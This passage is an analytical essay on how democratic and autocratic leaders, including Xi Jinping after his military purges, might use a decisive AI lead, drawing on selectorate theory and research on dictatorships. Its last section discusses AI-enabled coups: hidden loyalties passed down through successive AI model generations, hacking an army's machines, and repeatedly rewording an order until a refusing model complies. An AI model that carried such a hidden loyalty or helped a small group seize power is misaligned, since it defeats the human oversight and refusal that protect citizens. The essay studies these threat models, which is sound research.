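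A leader's own views also affect whether he enters a dispute. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, each leader attaches a private value to a dispute, which is high for a hawk and may be negative for a dove. He enters if this value is at least as great as the value of holding office multiplied by the fall in his chance of keeping it. If office is worth 100 to him and a dispute would cut that chance from 0.70 to 0.58, he must value the dispute at 12 or more, so only a hawk would enter. If a lead meant that the dispute would instead raise his chance to 0.88, he would enter unless he was a dove who disliked it by more than 18.

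Uncertainty also restrains leaders who are likely to stay in office. Suppose a leader stays in office if his overall performance is above zero. His expected performance is 1, and luck adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 1, so he has an 84% chance of staying. A risky dispute that doubles the standard deviation cuts this to 69%, even if the dispute is neither good nor bad for him on average. For a leader whose expected performance is −1, the same dispute raises the chance from 16% to 31%. Political scientists call taking such a risk "gambling for resurrection". An AI lead that made disputes both safer and more likely to succeed would give the popular leader a reason to start one too.

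The theory also has a gap for leaders who cannot run again. Democratic leaders are cautious in this theory because they could lose office, but American presidents may win only two elections, so a second-term president will leave office anyway. He may still care about his party or his reputation.

How far this applies depends on what counts as winning. A president would gain little from a victory in which a nuclear warhead reached an American city, so a 97% chance of an acceptable victory over China would require something close to a strategic monopoly. A much smaller lead could produce the same odds against a country without nuclear weapons, so the check that selectorate theory describes protects most countries less than it protects China.

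Leaders also act on what they believe the odds are. A president whose advisers or AI systems predicted almost certain victory would act on that prediction. The political penalty for defeat gives him a reason to check such advice carefully, but it cannot help him judge weapons that have never been used in a war.

### What might still restrain a leader with a large coalition

The illustration assumes that winning a war helps a leader stay in office, but a victory that led to a long and expensive occupation might not. Suppose the democrat's chance of staying in office after a victory were 0.7 instead of 0.9. He would then gain nothing by fighting instead of settling, even if he were certain to win. In general, if w, l and s are his chances of staying in office after a win, a loss and a settlement, he fights only when p, the probability of victory, is greater than (s − l)/(w − l). If w is no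 greater than s, no probability of victory is high enough.

Leaders with large coalitions may be especially exposed to such burdens, because Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that democracies demobilise much more slowly than autocracies after a war, which they take as a sign that democratic leaders work hard to secure the policies they fought for. A president who expected a hard occupation would therefore have a reason not to start the war, but if he started it anyway, he probably wouldn't withdraw troops as soon as the fighting ended. Machines that could police a conquered country would weaken this restraint, since fewer voters would have relatives serving there.

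A settlement may also give the coalition what it wants. If China agreed to limits on its AI programme, American voters would have the added safety without a war. If such an agreement gave a democratic leader a 0.88 chance of staying in office, he would need a chance of victory above 0.975 to prefer war. Since the other side can make the same calculation, a very large lead might result in more concessions and fewer wars.

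This prevents bloodshed but not domination. The rival concedes because it expects to lose, and the leader's supporters receive the benefits of its submission. An autocrat may find it easier to give in than an elected leader would. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues point out that a defeated autocrat can adopt the policies a victor wants as long as he can still pay his small coalition, whereas an elected leader has to satisfy a large part of the public. A democracy with an AI lead might therefore prefer to leave a compliant dictator in place.

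This kind of domination would hurt a leader at home only if voters valued other people's freedom or objected to coercion as such. Selectorate theory allows for this, because the public goods that voters want could include a reputation for fairness or a stable legal order, and a leader who destroyed either would be giving his coalition less of what it wanted. But the theory does not predict that voters will want these things. The restraint would come from their values, and a large coalition would only give the leader a reason to heed them.

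### Do democracies choose wars they can win?

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith, who proposed the claim about war, tested it in 2004 on data for up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993 and found support for it. Leaders with large coalitions were more selective than other leaders about fighting when the odds were not overwhelming, while leaders with small coalitions seemed to ignore the odds. Democracies were also selective about disputes short of war, though less so than about war. Elected leaders with an AI lead may therefore take steps short of war, such as a cyberattack or a blockade of chips, on weaker odds than they would accept for war.

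Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reached a similar conclusion in *Democracies at War* (2002), which found that democracies had won nearly all the wars they started, a much better record than that of autocracies. Reiter and Stam attributed this partly to leaders who fear the voters and so avoid wars they might lose, and partly to soldiers who fight better.

Alexander Downes challenged this finding in 2009. When he included wars that ended in a draw, which Reiter and Stam's main analysis had left out, and put states that joined a war after it began in a separate category, democracies no longer won significantly more often than other states. He also described how Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam despite doubts that the United States could win it, partly because he feared the political damage of losing South Vietnam without a fight. In terms of the illustration, Johnson thought a settlement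 would hurt him almost as much as a defeat. If s is 0.2 and the other figures are unchanged, a democratic leader would fight whenever the chance of victory is above 12.5%.

Downes's critique weakens selectorate theory but does not make democracies look safer. If he is right, voters do not reliably keep their leaders out of wars that may go badly, and they can push a leader into one. In that case, an AI lead would remove a restraint that was already weaker than the theory suggests.

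A high rate of victory would not prove that democratic leaders choose their wars carefully, because democracies might win for other reasons. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss argue in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* that democracies fight alongside larger and more powerful coalitions of states. If democracies win because of their allies, they have needed those allies' consent to win, and a state with an AI lead might no longer need it.

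Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, offer a different reason. They argue, with examples from the Second World War, that autocrats are more likely to have a commitment problem that keeps their generals from using their expertise on the battlefield. If so, democracies may win more often simply because their enemies fight badly. It is therefore more informative to compare a leader's decisions with his odds beforehand, as the 2004 study did, than to count victories, though the comparison depends on how well researchers can estimate those odds.

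### The dispute over measuring the winning coalition

The theory has a more basic statistical problem. Democracies have large winning coalitions, but they also have free newspapers, independent courts and other features that could affect policy. To test the theory, a researcher has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of these other features.

Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book had controlled for democracy incorrectly. The book used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then used only the residual, the part of the score that W and S did not predict, as its control. Democracy and coalition size have a correlation of 0.8 in these data, and the procedure attributed all of their overlap to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W was as biased as if the book had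 left democracy out.

The bias was often large. In the book's model of national savings, for example, the coefficient on W was 12.64, so larger coalitions went with higher savings. When Clarke and Stone put the original measures of democracy and income back in, the coefficient became −2.58 and was no longer statistically significant. They reran 70 regressions this way. Support for the theory disappeared in 33, and in another 20 the original estimate of the effect was at least twice as large as it should have been.

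The book had reported that larger coalitions were associated with less war. Clarke and Stone reran three of its estimates on 1,613 observations. A negative coefficient means less war.

| Measure and model | Coefficient in the book | Coefficient with the original controls |
|---|---|---|
| W | −2.11 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| W/S | −2.59 | 0.67 (not significant) |
| W, also controlling for type of government | −1.61 | 1.84 (significant) |

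All three signs reversed. With democracy held constant, these data give no reason to think that a larger coalition makes a country more peaceful, and some evidence that it makes a country less peaceful. But the test measures how often countries go to war. A leader who avoided every doubtful war and started every easy one might fight as often as anyone else, so the result does not refute the claim that democracies choose wars they can win.

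The measure of W is a problem for both sides. The book built it from four yes-or-no questions about whether the government is civilian, whether people compete to become its leader, whether that competition is open, and whether stable political groups compete for influence. The score can take only five values, and any full democracy should get the highest one, whatever share of the voters its leader needs. Clarke and Stone also found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S, so it is practically impossible with these data to separate the effect of needing many supporters from the effect of having supporters who are hard to replace.

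It also limits what their correction can show. Three of the four questions used to measure W come from the same Polity project as the democracy score they use as a control. Once the model includes that score, the remaining variation in W may have little to do with the number of supporters a leader needs.

Clarke and Stone tried to avoid this problem by using the political scientist Bingham Powell's data on the share of voters whose parties entered the government. Of 32 tests using this measure, two supported the theory, ten contradicted it, 17 were inconclusive and three had too few data. The share measures W/S more directly, but the data cover only 20 countries. Powell collected them to study representation in democracies, so they provide little evidence about the difference between a government that needs half the voters and one that needs a few generals.

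The *American Political Science Review* published a version of the critique in 2008 with a reply from the theory's four authors. They accepted that using residuals had been a mistake and ran new tests that controlled for parts of democracy not already included in W. They reported that coalition size still predicted most of the public and private goods they examined. These results support much of the theory's account of government spending, but its prediction about an AI lead depends on a different claim, that leaders weigh the odds of war according to how many supporters they need.

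### Evidence on powerful democracies

In the newest test, Valenzuela Correa and Smith studied militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war, in 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. They tested the theory only indirectly, because they classified countries by their Polity democracy score and did not measure W.

In their first months in office, democratic and autocratic leaders started disputes at similar rates. Over time, autocrats became more likely to start them and democrats less likely. The model predicts the rise for autocrats, whose supporters become more loyal, but a roughly constant rate for democrats. Valenzuela Correa and Smith suggest that democratic leaders deal early with the issues they care about most. Being close to an election made no consistent difference.

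The study also measured each country's power as its share of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources. Powerful countries were much more likely to start disputes, and in the main analysis this was about equally true of democracies and autocracies. When Valenzuela Correa and Smith controlled for income, population and economic growth, which restricted them to a shorter period, power was still strongly connected with whether a democracy started disputes but had no clear connection with whether an autocracy did. They estimated that an additional tenth of the world's resources roughly doubled a democracy's odds of starting a dispute in a given month and multiplied its odds of starting a violent one by 2.7.

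In that analysis, weak democracies were less likely than comparable autocracies to start disputes. The estimates imply that for a leader who has just taken office, the difference disappears when the country holds about a tenth of the world's resources. Above that level, the democracy is more likely to start a dispute. This is roughly the pattern to expect if elected leaders are cautious mainly because they might lose a war.

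This result is weak evidence. Few democracies have been that powerful, so it may largely reflect the history of the United States, which had alliances and interests worldwide in the years the data cover. It also does not appear when Valenzuela Correa and Smith compare each country with itself over time, though that version leaves out the economic controls. A country's share of steel production and soldiers is also only a rough guide to its odds in a particular dispute. Still, power does not make democracies significantly less likely to start disputes in any of these analyses.

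## The view that autocrats are checked by their own elites

Selectorate theory focuses on how many people's support a leader needs. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who studies the foreign policy of dictatorships, focuses on whether those people can act together against him. She argues that a dictator has much the same reasons for caution as an elected leader if his colleagues can remove him, but not if he controls their careers and the secret police. If she is right, knowing that a government is an autocracy is not enough to predict what it would do with an AI lead.

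### When officials can remove a dictator

In 2008 Weeks compared removing a dictator to a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters catch a stag only if they all take part. A hunter who doubts the others does better to hunt rabbits. An official who joins a successful plot gains influence under the new leader, but if the plot fails, he may lose his job or his life.

Suppose an insider is deciding whether to join a plot against the autocrat. Success is worth 1 to him, failure is worth −L, and keeping quiet is worth 0 whether or not the plot succeeds. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% if the worst he faces is early retirement and L is 1, and 90% if he faces execution and L is 9.

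A plotter cannot judge his odds of success without sounding out other people, any of whom may inform on him. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, he has about a 60% chance of keeping his secret after approaching ten colleagues, and about a 21% chance after approaching 30. Control of the intelligence services therefore matters a great deal, and AI surveillance could strengthen it.

To gain from a plot, officials also have to survive the leader's fall. The Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie raised many of his ministers from obscurity, so they would probably have lost everything if he fell. Even a successful plot would leave a minister in that position worse off, so better odds of success would not persuade him to join.

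To check a leader, elites must also know what he is doing. Weeks points out that even a dictator who censors the newspapers can hardly hide from his own ministers a public threat or a retreat from one. But he could confine a secret cyber operation to a few loyal specialists and tell the rest of the leadership afterwards.

### Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein

In October 1964 the Soviet leadership called Nikita Khrushchev back from his holiday and forced him to retire. The plotters had first secured the support of the KGB, regional party officials, and majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. After Stalin's death the party had also taken away the KGB's power to try and sentence people, so plotters were less likely to be executed if they failed. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts under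 his successor, Leonid Brezhnev.

Saddam Hussein made sure that nobody in Iraq could check his power. Days after he became president in 1979, he had dozens of senior members of his party arrested and made some of their colleagues join the firing squads. The army's chief of staff later said that neither he nor the defence minister knew about the 1990 invasion of Kuwait until it was under way. They could not have advised against it, and nobody removed Saddam after Iraq's defeat.

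The contrast fits Weeks's argument, but the Soviet case is less reassuring than it looks. Khrushchev's colleagues had approved his decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. They removed him two years after the crisis, at least as much for his failures at home as for Cuba. Joseph Torigian, a historian of the Soviet and Chinese parties, argues in his 2022 book on the power struggles after Stalin and Mao that prestige, compromising information and control of the security forces mattered more than formal votes.

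### Why other countries believe some dictators' threats

If colleagues can punish a dictator for backing down, foreign governments should take his threats more seriously. Weeks tested this by looking at whether the target of a threat or attack responded with military action in militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999. She controlled for the two sides' military power, distance from each other, alliances and the issue at stake.

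Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a whole, but when Weeks separated the autocracies by type, this advantage did not hold against every type. Targets resisted established democracies and single-party regimes at about the same estimated rate, 27%. The rate was 48% for personalist regimes, in which the leader controls appointments and the security forces. It was 37% for military regimes, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish them from democracies. A larger winning coalition predicted less resistance when considered alone, but not once Weeks included regime type. That suggests the number of supporters matters less than their ability to act together.

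The test is indirect, since a target may give way for reasons unrelated to the other leader's political future. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated the costs of backing down with a model of how disputes unfold. They found that these costs also depend on whether a country has a free press, how it appoints and removes its leader, and any history of rivalry with its opponent. They calculated that larger costs would make the world more peaceful, partly because potential opponents would start fewer disputes.

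A state with an AI lead might use the same credibility to coerce others. If a Chinese leader's colleagues would punish him for backing down, an American president would have more reason to believe the Chinese leader's ultimatum. But his colleagues would have much less reason to punish him for breaking a promise of restraint if he won. Patell and Guest found the same problem with American voters.

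### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) turned from studying threats to studying who starts conflicts. She sorted dictatorships by whether the leader's colleagues could hold him to account and whether civilians or military officers dominated the government.

| Type | Who dominates the government | Can colleagues hold the leader to account? | Example |
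|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilians | Yes | The Soviet Union after Stalin |
| Junta | Officers | Yes | Argentina, 1976–1983 |
| Boss | Civilians | No | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | Officers | No | Uganda under Idi Amin |

Weeks built the types from yes-or-no questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had used to classify dictatorships. Some are about personal rule, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether people need his favour to reach high office. Others are about the army's role, such as whether the leader is an officer and whether officers run ministries unrelated to defence. Weeks then compared how often governments of each type started militarised disputes with other countries after 1945.

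Machines were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were all more likely to start them than machines were. Weeks argues that bosses and strongmen are more aggressive because nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and because the people who reach such positions tend to be readier than others to use force. In juntas, officers can punish the leader, but they are less sceptical of force than civilian officials are.

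Argentina illustrates the problem with juntas. Its officers removed three of their own leaders in seven years, including Leopoldo Galtieri, who lost office within days of Argentina's defeat in the Falklands War in 1982. He was already answerable to them before the war, but that did not prevent the invasion. In her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks examines this junta alongside Saddam, Stalin, wartime Japan and the North Vietnamese communists, and asks why some leaders are punished for a failed war while others survive all but the worst defeats.

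A large AI lead would weaken the elites' threat to punish a failed war, just as it would weaken the voters'. But a dictator's colleagues have another reason to object, which voters rarely think about. A general secretary who had just subdued the United States would be much harder to remove, so his colleagues might prefer a stalemate abroad to a leader who no longer needed them.

Weeks's comparison with democracies is also only moderately reassuring, since democracies have started many wars against weak opponents. Machines have also attacked weaker countries. Soviet leaders sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 after long discussion in the Politburo, and a small group of them decided to invade Afghanistan in 1979. China invaded Vietnam that same year, when Deng Xiaoping shared power with other veterans of the revolution.

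Other researchers agree on the broad pattern but not on its cause. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, summarise earlier work which found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist ones more prone to conflict. Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the offensive*, think political scientists pay too much attention to whether one man makes the decisions. They think the institution that keeps the regime in power matters more. A regime that relies on its army has a weaker hold on society than one with a strong party, so it has more reason to seek support through conflict abroad. On that view, China's huge party would make it relatively cautious even if its leader, Xi Jinping, decided everything himself.

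Geography may also explain part of the difference. Countries with dangerous neighbours may be more likely both to hand power to officers and to get into fights, in which case the officers are not the cause of the fights.

Newer work treats personal rule as a matter of degree. In 2018, Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published a yearly score of personal rule, which lets researchers track a leader as he takes power from his colleagues. Christopher Way and Weeks found in 2014 that personalist dictators were substantially more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons. The pursuit of nuclear weapons is probably the closest precedent for a race to a decisive technology, so this finding suggests that the autocrats with the fewest checks would be the most eager to join such a race.

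### The danger of a strong army

A dictator needs a capable army to conquer other countries, but a capable army can also depose him. Many dictators therefore weaken their own forces by promoting loyal officers over competent ones, rotating commanders before they can build a following, and setting up rival units to watch one another. Saddam Hussein, for example, used the Republican Guard to protect himself from the regular army, and the Special Republican Guard to protect himself from both the army and the Republican Guard.

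Such precautions restrain a dictator indirectly, by making his wars more likely to fail. The generals Kedziora and Stone described, who could not use their expertise on the battlefield, served under leaders with this problem. This protects other countries poorly, though, because a leader may not realise how much he has damaged his army until he attacks someone. Officers who fear arrest also have good reason to tell him that his forces are ready.

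R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged the idea of a dilemma in 2015. They argue that a serious foreign threat tends to keep an army loyal, because officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies abroad, and that uncertainty about the threat makes disloyalty likely. By this reasoning, a ruler with a decisive advantage over every other state would have more to fear from his generals, because they could depose him without worrying about an invasion. The danger would be smaller if AI systems that answered only to him did the fighting.

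### Who can still refuse Xi Jinping?

China is the autocracy closest to the lead in AI. The Communist Party's charter appears to provide for collective control. The Central Committee elects the general secretary and the Politburo, which acts for the committee between meetings. The Central Committee also decides who sits on the party's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In principle, the committee could therefore remove Xi much as the Soviet Central Committee removed Khrushchev.

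A majority of China's military commission cannot overrule its chairman, because the constitution gives him overall responsibility for its work. Xi chairs both the party commission and the state body that mirrors it. The national legislature formally decides questions of war and peace and confirms changes to the state commission, but the army answers to the party. The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) accordingly describes a purge of generals as a party matter.

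The Chinese Communist Party forced out Hu Yaobang as general secretary in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but Deng Xiaoping and other elders, several of them officially retired, had the decisive say. No comparable group stands above Xi. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the operation.

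In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit of two consecutive terms for the state presidency by 2,958 votes to two. The change had little direct legal effect on Xi's power, because the presidency is largely ceremonial and his party and military posts never had a formal term limit. But it removed a date by which his colleagues could expect a successor. An official who disagrees with a leader may find it easier to wait five years for him to retire than to plot against him, and easier to stand up to him if he will soon be gone. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* predicts that Xi will extend his rule for another five years at a party congress in the second half of 2027.

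Xi has meanwhile removed most of the officers around him. Of the military commission's seven members in 2022, the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, in June 2024, and He Weidong and Miao Hua in October 2025. In January 2026 it placed two more under investigation, Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. According to The Rio Times, the army's newspaper accused them of damaging Xi's authority. The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026) reported that the legislature removed the two men from the state commission in late August. The Politburo expelled them from the party in September. In *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, Ruberry (2026) reports that the official allegations against two top generals that month were disloyalty and corruption.

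Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain on the commission. Zhang built his career enforcing discipline and has not been an operational commander. The military's Cyberspace Force has reported directly to the commission since 2024, so an AI-assisted attack on another country's networks could go ahead with very few senior officers involved in the decision.

The purge reaches far below the commission. By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. In *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed*, Singh interviews Suyash Desai, an analyst of the Chinese military, who puts the losses at over 55% of officers with three stars or more. The Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, lost one commander in 2023 and his replacement in October 2025, and no successor has appeared in public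 since.

The civilian body that could in theory dismiss Xi has shrunk as well. The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, 16 of them from the military, according to Cotidianul's *Număr record de excluderi din Partidul Comunist Chinez*. That brought the total for Xi's third term to 51, compared with five in his second and 35 in his first. Prokerala's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) reports that 162 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended, as did 117 of the 171 alternates. About a quarter of the committee was therefore absent, which left fewer colleagues for an official to sound out.

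Specialists disagree about what the purge shows about Xi's power. The party says he has fought corruption and, in the words of an official quoted in *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), "eliminated serious hidden dangers". The article also mentions analysts who think he is clearing the way for another term. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China, quoted in Cotidianul, calls the campaign an effort to consolidate and maintain authority, and expects its extent to depend more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption there is.

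Su Tzu-yun, a defence researcher in Taiwan, suggests that the empty seats may strengthen Xi's hold on the military while leaving the commission less able to function. Chen Pokong, a China analyst based in the United States, instead thinks the vacancies reflect insecurity and unresolved struggles at the top, and he takes the fall of officials from Xi's inner circle as a sign that Xi's control over the army is weakening. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* relays both opinions from The Epoch Times, a newspaper with a long record of hostility to the Communist Party.

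Su's reading fits the public record better. Xi has removed five of his six colleagues on the commission, including a general with his own power base, and nobody has visibly stopped him. By Weeks's criteria, Xi's government now looks much more like a boss regime than a machine. But outsiders know little about what happens inside the leadership, and people also thought Khrushchev was secure before his colleagues removed him.

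Officials who are afraid to refuse an order openly may still evade it. Xi warned in January 2026 about "two-faced" officials who profess loyalty while they defy orders and serve their own interests. Evasion could slow a long campaign that needs thousands of administrators and engineers. It would do much less to stop a single cyberattack or an ultimatum, since a small group could deliver either in a day.

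For now, the purge probably also makes a large war less attractive. Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute say it raises serious questions about the military's leadership and combat readiness, even as China displays formidable new equipment. But Xi can fill the empty posts, perhaps at the congress in 2027, and the new generals will know, as he does, what happened to their predecessors.

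### Checks before a decision and after it

Many of the checks in both kinds of state act only after an attack.

| Check | When it acts | What foreign governments can see |
|---|---|---|
| A democratic legislature's control of money and authority | Before, if the leader asks for approval | The vote and most of the debate |
| Elections | After, unless the leader fears them in advance | The date, the candidates and the result |
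| Debate in a collective leadership, as in a machine | Before, if the leader consults his colleagues | Rumours, and whether he has powerful rivals |
| Removal by party colleagues or officers | After, unless the leader fears it in advance | Past removals, seldom a plot in progress |
| Refusal by soldiers or officials | When the order arrives | Usually nothing until later |

An autocracy run by a party elite could have a stronger check on its leader before an attack than a democracy has, if its general secretary must persuade a dozen wary colleagues while a president can order a strike alone. The democracy's advantage is that foreigners can watch most of its checks at work and can tell when they stop working.

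Outsiders can learn something about autocracies too. Weeks requires only that they can see whether a leader has rivals who could remove him, not what those rivals think. In 1963 The Times of London reported that Khrushchev faced a crisis, then that he had regained some support, and finally that he would keep his job. He fell 17 months after the last report, but the reports had given Western governments good reason to think he was answerable to someone. Today they can see from the list of empty seats that Xi has few such rivals.

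Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders argued in 2020 that regime type still matters, because leaders of democracies start with more constraints and find them harder to escape. Autocrats have more freedom to loosen their own constraints, or to tighten them when it suits them. That helps to explain how the constraints on China's leadership could change so much under one leader without a revolution or a new constitution.

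Democratic leaders can also weaken their own elites, though usually more slowly. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright found that democracy was more likely to erode under leaders whose parties existed mainly to further their personal careers. Politicians in such a party owe their positions to the leader and have little to gain by opposing him, much like Haile Selassie's ministers. Foreign governments may also doubt a democracy whose rules are new or changing. In Weeks's estimates, targets resisted threats from democracies less than three years old 44% of the time, nearly as often as they resisted threats from personalist dictators.

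## The view that AI removes the people on whom checks depend

Leaders need the support of people who could remove them, such as a dictator's generals or a president's voters. Rulers have often shared power with people whose work, taxes or obedience they could not do without. If AI systems did the work, earned the state's revenue and carried out its orders, a leader would have less reason to give anyone a say. In selectorate theory, this means that the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, would shrink even if the constitution stayed the same.

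Writers who make this argument disagree about whether soldiers, taxpayers or officials matter most. The answer affects how soon the danger could arrive, because a coup needs only a few loyal units, while a state needs an automated economy before it can do without its taxpayers.

### Why rulers shared power

Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why elites extended the vote and finds several practical reasons. Governments needed large armies, and people with political rights were easier to recruit. Governments also needed taxes to pay for wars, and taxpayers asked for a say in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around the time of major wars. Industrial employers also came to depend on educated workers. Von Knebel gives less weight to the fear of revolt, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic.

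This history gives the argument some support, but a state's need for people has never guaranteed them a say. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War and gave them no real vote. Democracies, for their part, have not withdrawn the vote when they stopped needing people as soldiers. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was conscripting young men for Vietnam, and kept it there after conscription ended in 1973. But the government still needed those people as workers and taxpayers. An automated economy would remove that need too, and no country has been in that position.

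### Cheap occupation abroad, cheap repression at home

*Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, starts from the choice every state faces between making the things it wants, buying them from other countries, and taking them. Suppose a product of a foreign territory would cost 8 to make at home, 6 to buy, and 9 to take, with the cost of taking it high because soldiers would have to hold the territory. The state would buy the product, but if military robots cut the cost of taking it to 4, the state would do better to invade.

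Gartzke therefore thinks that "a second colonial era may emerge", in which advanced countries rule places that cannot defend themselves against robots. He expects these countries to be motivated more by strategy than by plunder. A powerful state might topple uncooperative governments, as the United States did in Iraq, and be more patient afterwards because staying would be cheap.

A shortage of people has often limited occupations. The US Army's 2006 manual on counterinsurgency gave 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants as the usual minimum. For Iraq, which had about 25 million people in 2003, that meant 500,000, but the United States never had more than about 170,000 troops there. If machines did nine-tenths of the work, 50,000 people would be enough. But patrols are only part of an occupation. Britain relied mostly on Indian soldiers and clerks to rule India. A government running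 a modern economy abroad would need local engineers, doctors and officials unless AI could do their jobs too.

The same machines would make repression cheaper at home. In one of Gartzke's models of domestic politics, a government extracts wealth from its people, shares it with its winning coalition and represses everyone else. It tolerates democracy when repression would cost more than it brought in. For example, a government that could extract 10 would leave people alone if repression cost 12, but would repress them if it cost 5. In his other model, people want different policies, and democracy is possible when their preferences are close enough that fighting would be pointless. When repression costs little, the side that has the robots finds even a small disagreement worth fighting over.

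Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, because a government cannot easily force people to think well and has to reward them instead. This protects programmers and scientists only as long as people do the thinking. He also calls it a myth that automation will make war costless. A country that cannot kill an invader's soldiers may attack the invader's civilians instead, so people in the dominant country could be in more danger. He is uncertain whether there will be more or less war overall. He expects more small wars between unequal powers, but also expects some weak states to give in without a fight.

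### A coup with few accomplices

Easier repression helps a government that already holds power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a president, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize power. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with enough autonomous weapons would not have to persuade any soldiers. His force would not need to match the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

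The simplest method is open loyalty. In a crisis, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which takes priority. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may follow it. The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could have those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and the army would eventually buy systems that had it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, hack the army's machines or design its own weapons.

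Forethought points out that a coup in the country with the leading AI could let the new rulers take control of the rest of the world. The people who might have objected to dominating other countries would have lost their power before the question arose.

All of this would require AI far more capable than today's. Open and secret loyalty would also require armies and governments to deploy it widely. At present, it would be very hard for anyone to hide a loyalty in a major model without colleagues noticing. Forethought expects competition between armies to speed up deployment. A government that thought it was losing a war might well accept robots that worked even if their chain of command was badly designed.

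### The arithmetic of refusal

The number of people a leader needs matters because any of them may refuse. Suppose that an unlawful order needs 50 people and that each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If automation cuts the number to five, the chance that all comply rises to about 77%.

| People needed | All comply if each refuses 1% of the time | All comply if each refuses 5% of the time | All comply if each refuses 20% of the time |
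|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |

These figures probably overstate how well people restrain a leader. Soldiers share their training and their fears, so they tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose nine times in ten nobody in a unit would refuse, and one time in ten the mood is so bad that each person refuses with probability 0.5. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but all 50 soldiers now comply about 90% of the time.

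A leader can also replace people who refuse. With ten spares, the leader in the original example would find 50 willing people more than 99.9% of the time. Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989 did not stop the operation in Beijing. Refusal stops an order mainly when the people who refuse have rare skills, or when replacing them takes so long that news of the order spreads.

Copies of one AI system are like a military unit whose members always make the same decision. If a single model runs all the drones and has a 95% chance of obeying an order, the chance that every drone obeys is about 95%, whether there are 50 drones or 50,000. Likewise, if the system were built to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system is built to refuse such orders, and on who decides that.

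Even a system that usually refuses may offer little protection if a leader can keep trying. A person remembers the first request, but an operator can restart a model and reword the order. If the model refused 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 92%.

### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that voting is only the visible part of what keeps a state working for its citizens, and that the state's need for their labour and cooperation may matter more. Tax collection, for example, works because most people comply without force. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others bring the government down.

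An AI system might replace any of these people because it is cheaper or faster. A government that kept its human staff could fall behind its rivals, and leaders may prefer AI subordinates because they cannot build a following of their own. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and an oversight board might need more AI to understand what those systems were doing.

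A country racing for an AI lead has an especially strong reason to automate its army and administration quickly. The government most able to dominate other countries might therefore also be the one that depends least on its own people.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on governments' financial incentives. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If most income came from AI, that return would disappear. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, which relies on income from oil or minerals, but they think the effect of AI would be stronger. Oil runs out and people have to pump it, while AI keeps improving and could also replace officials and soldiers.

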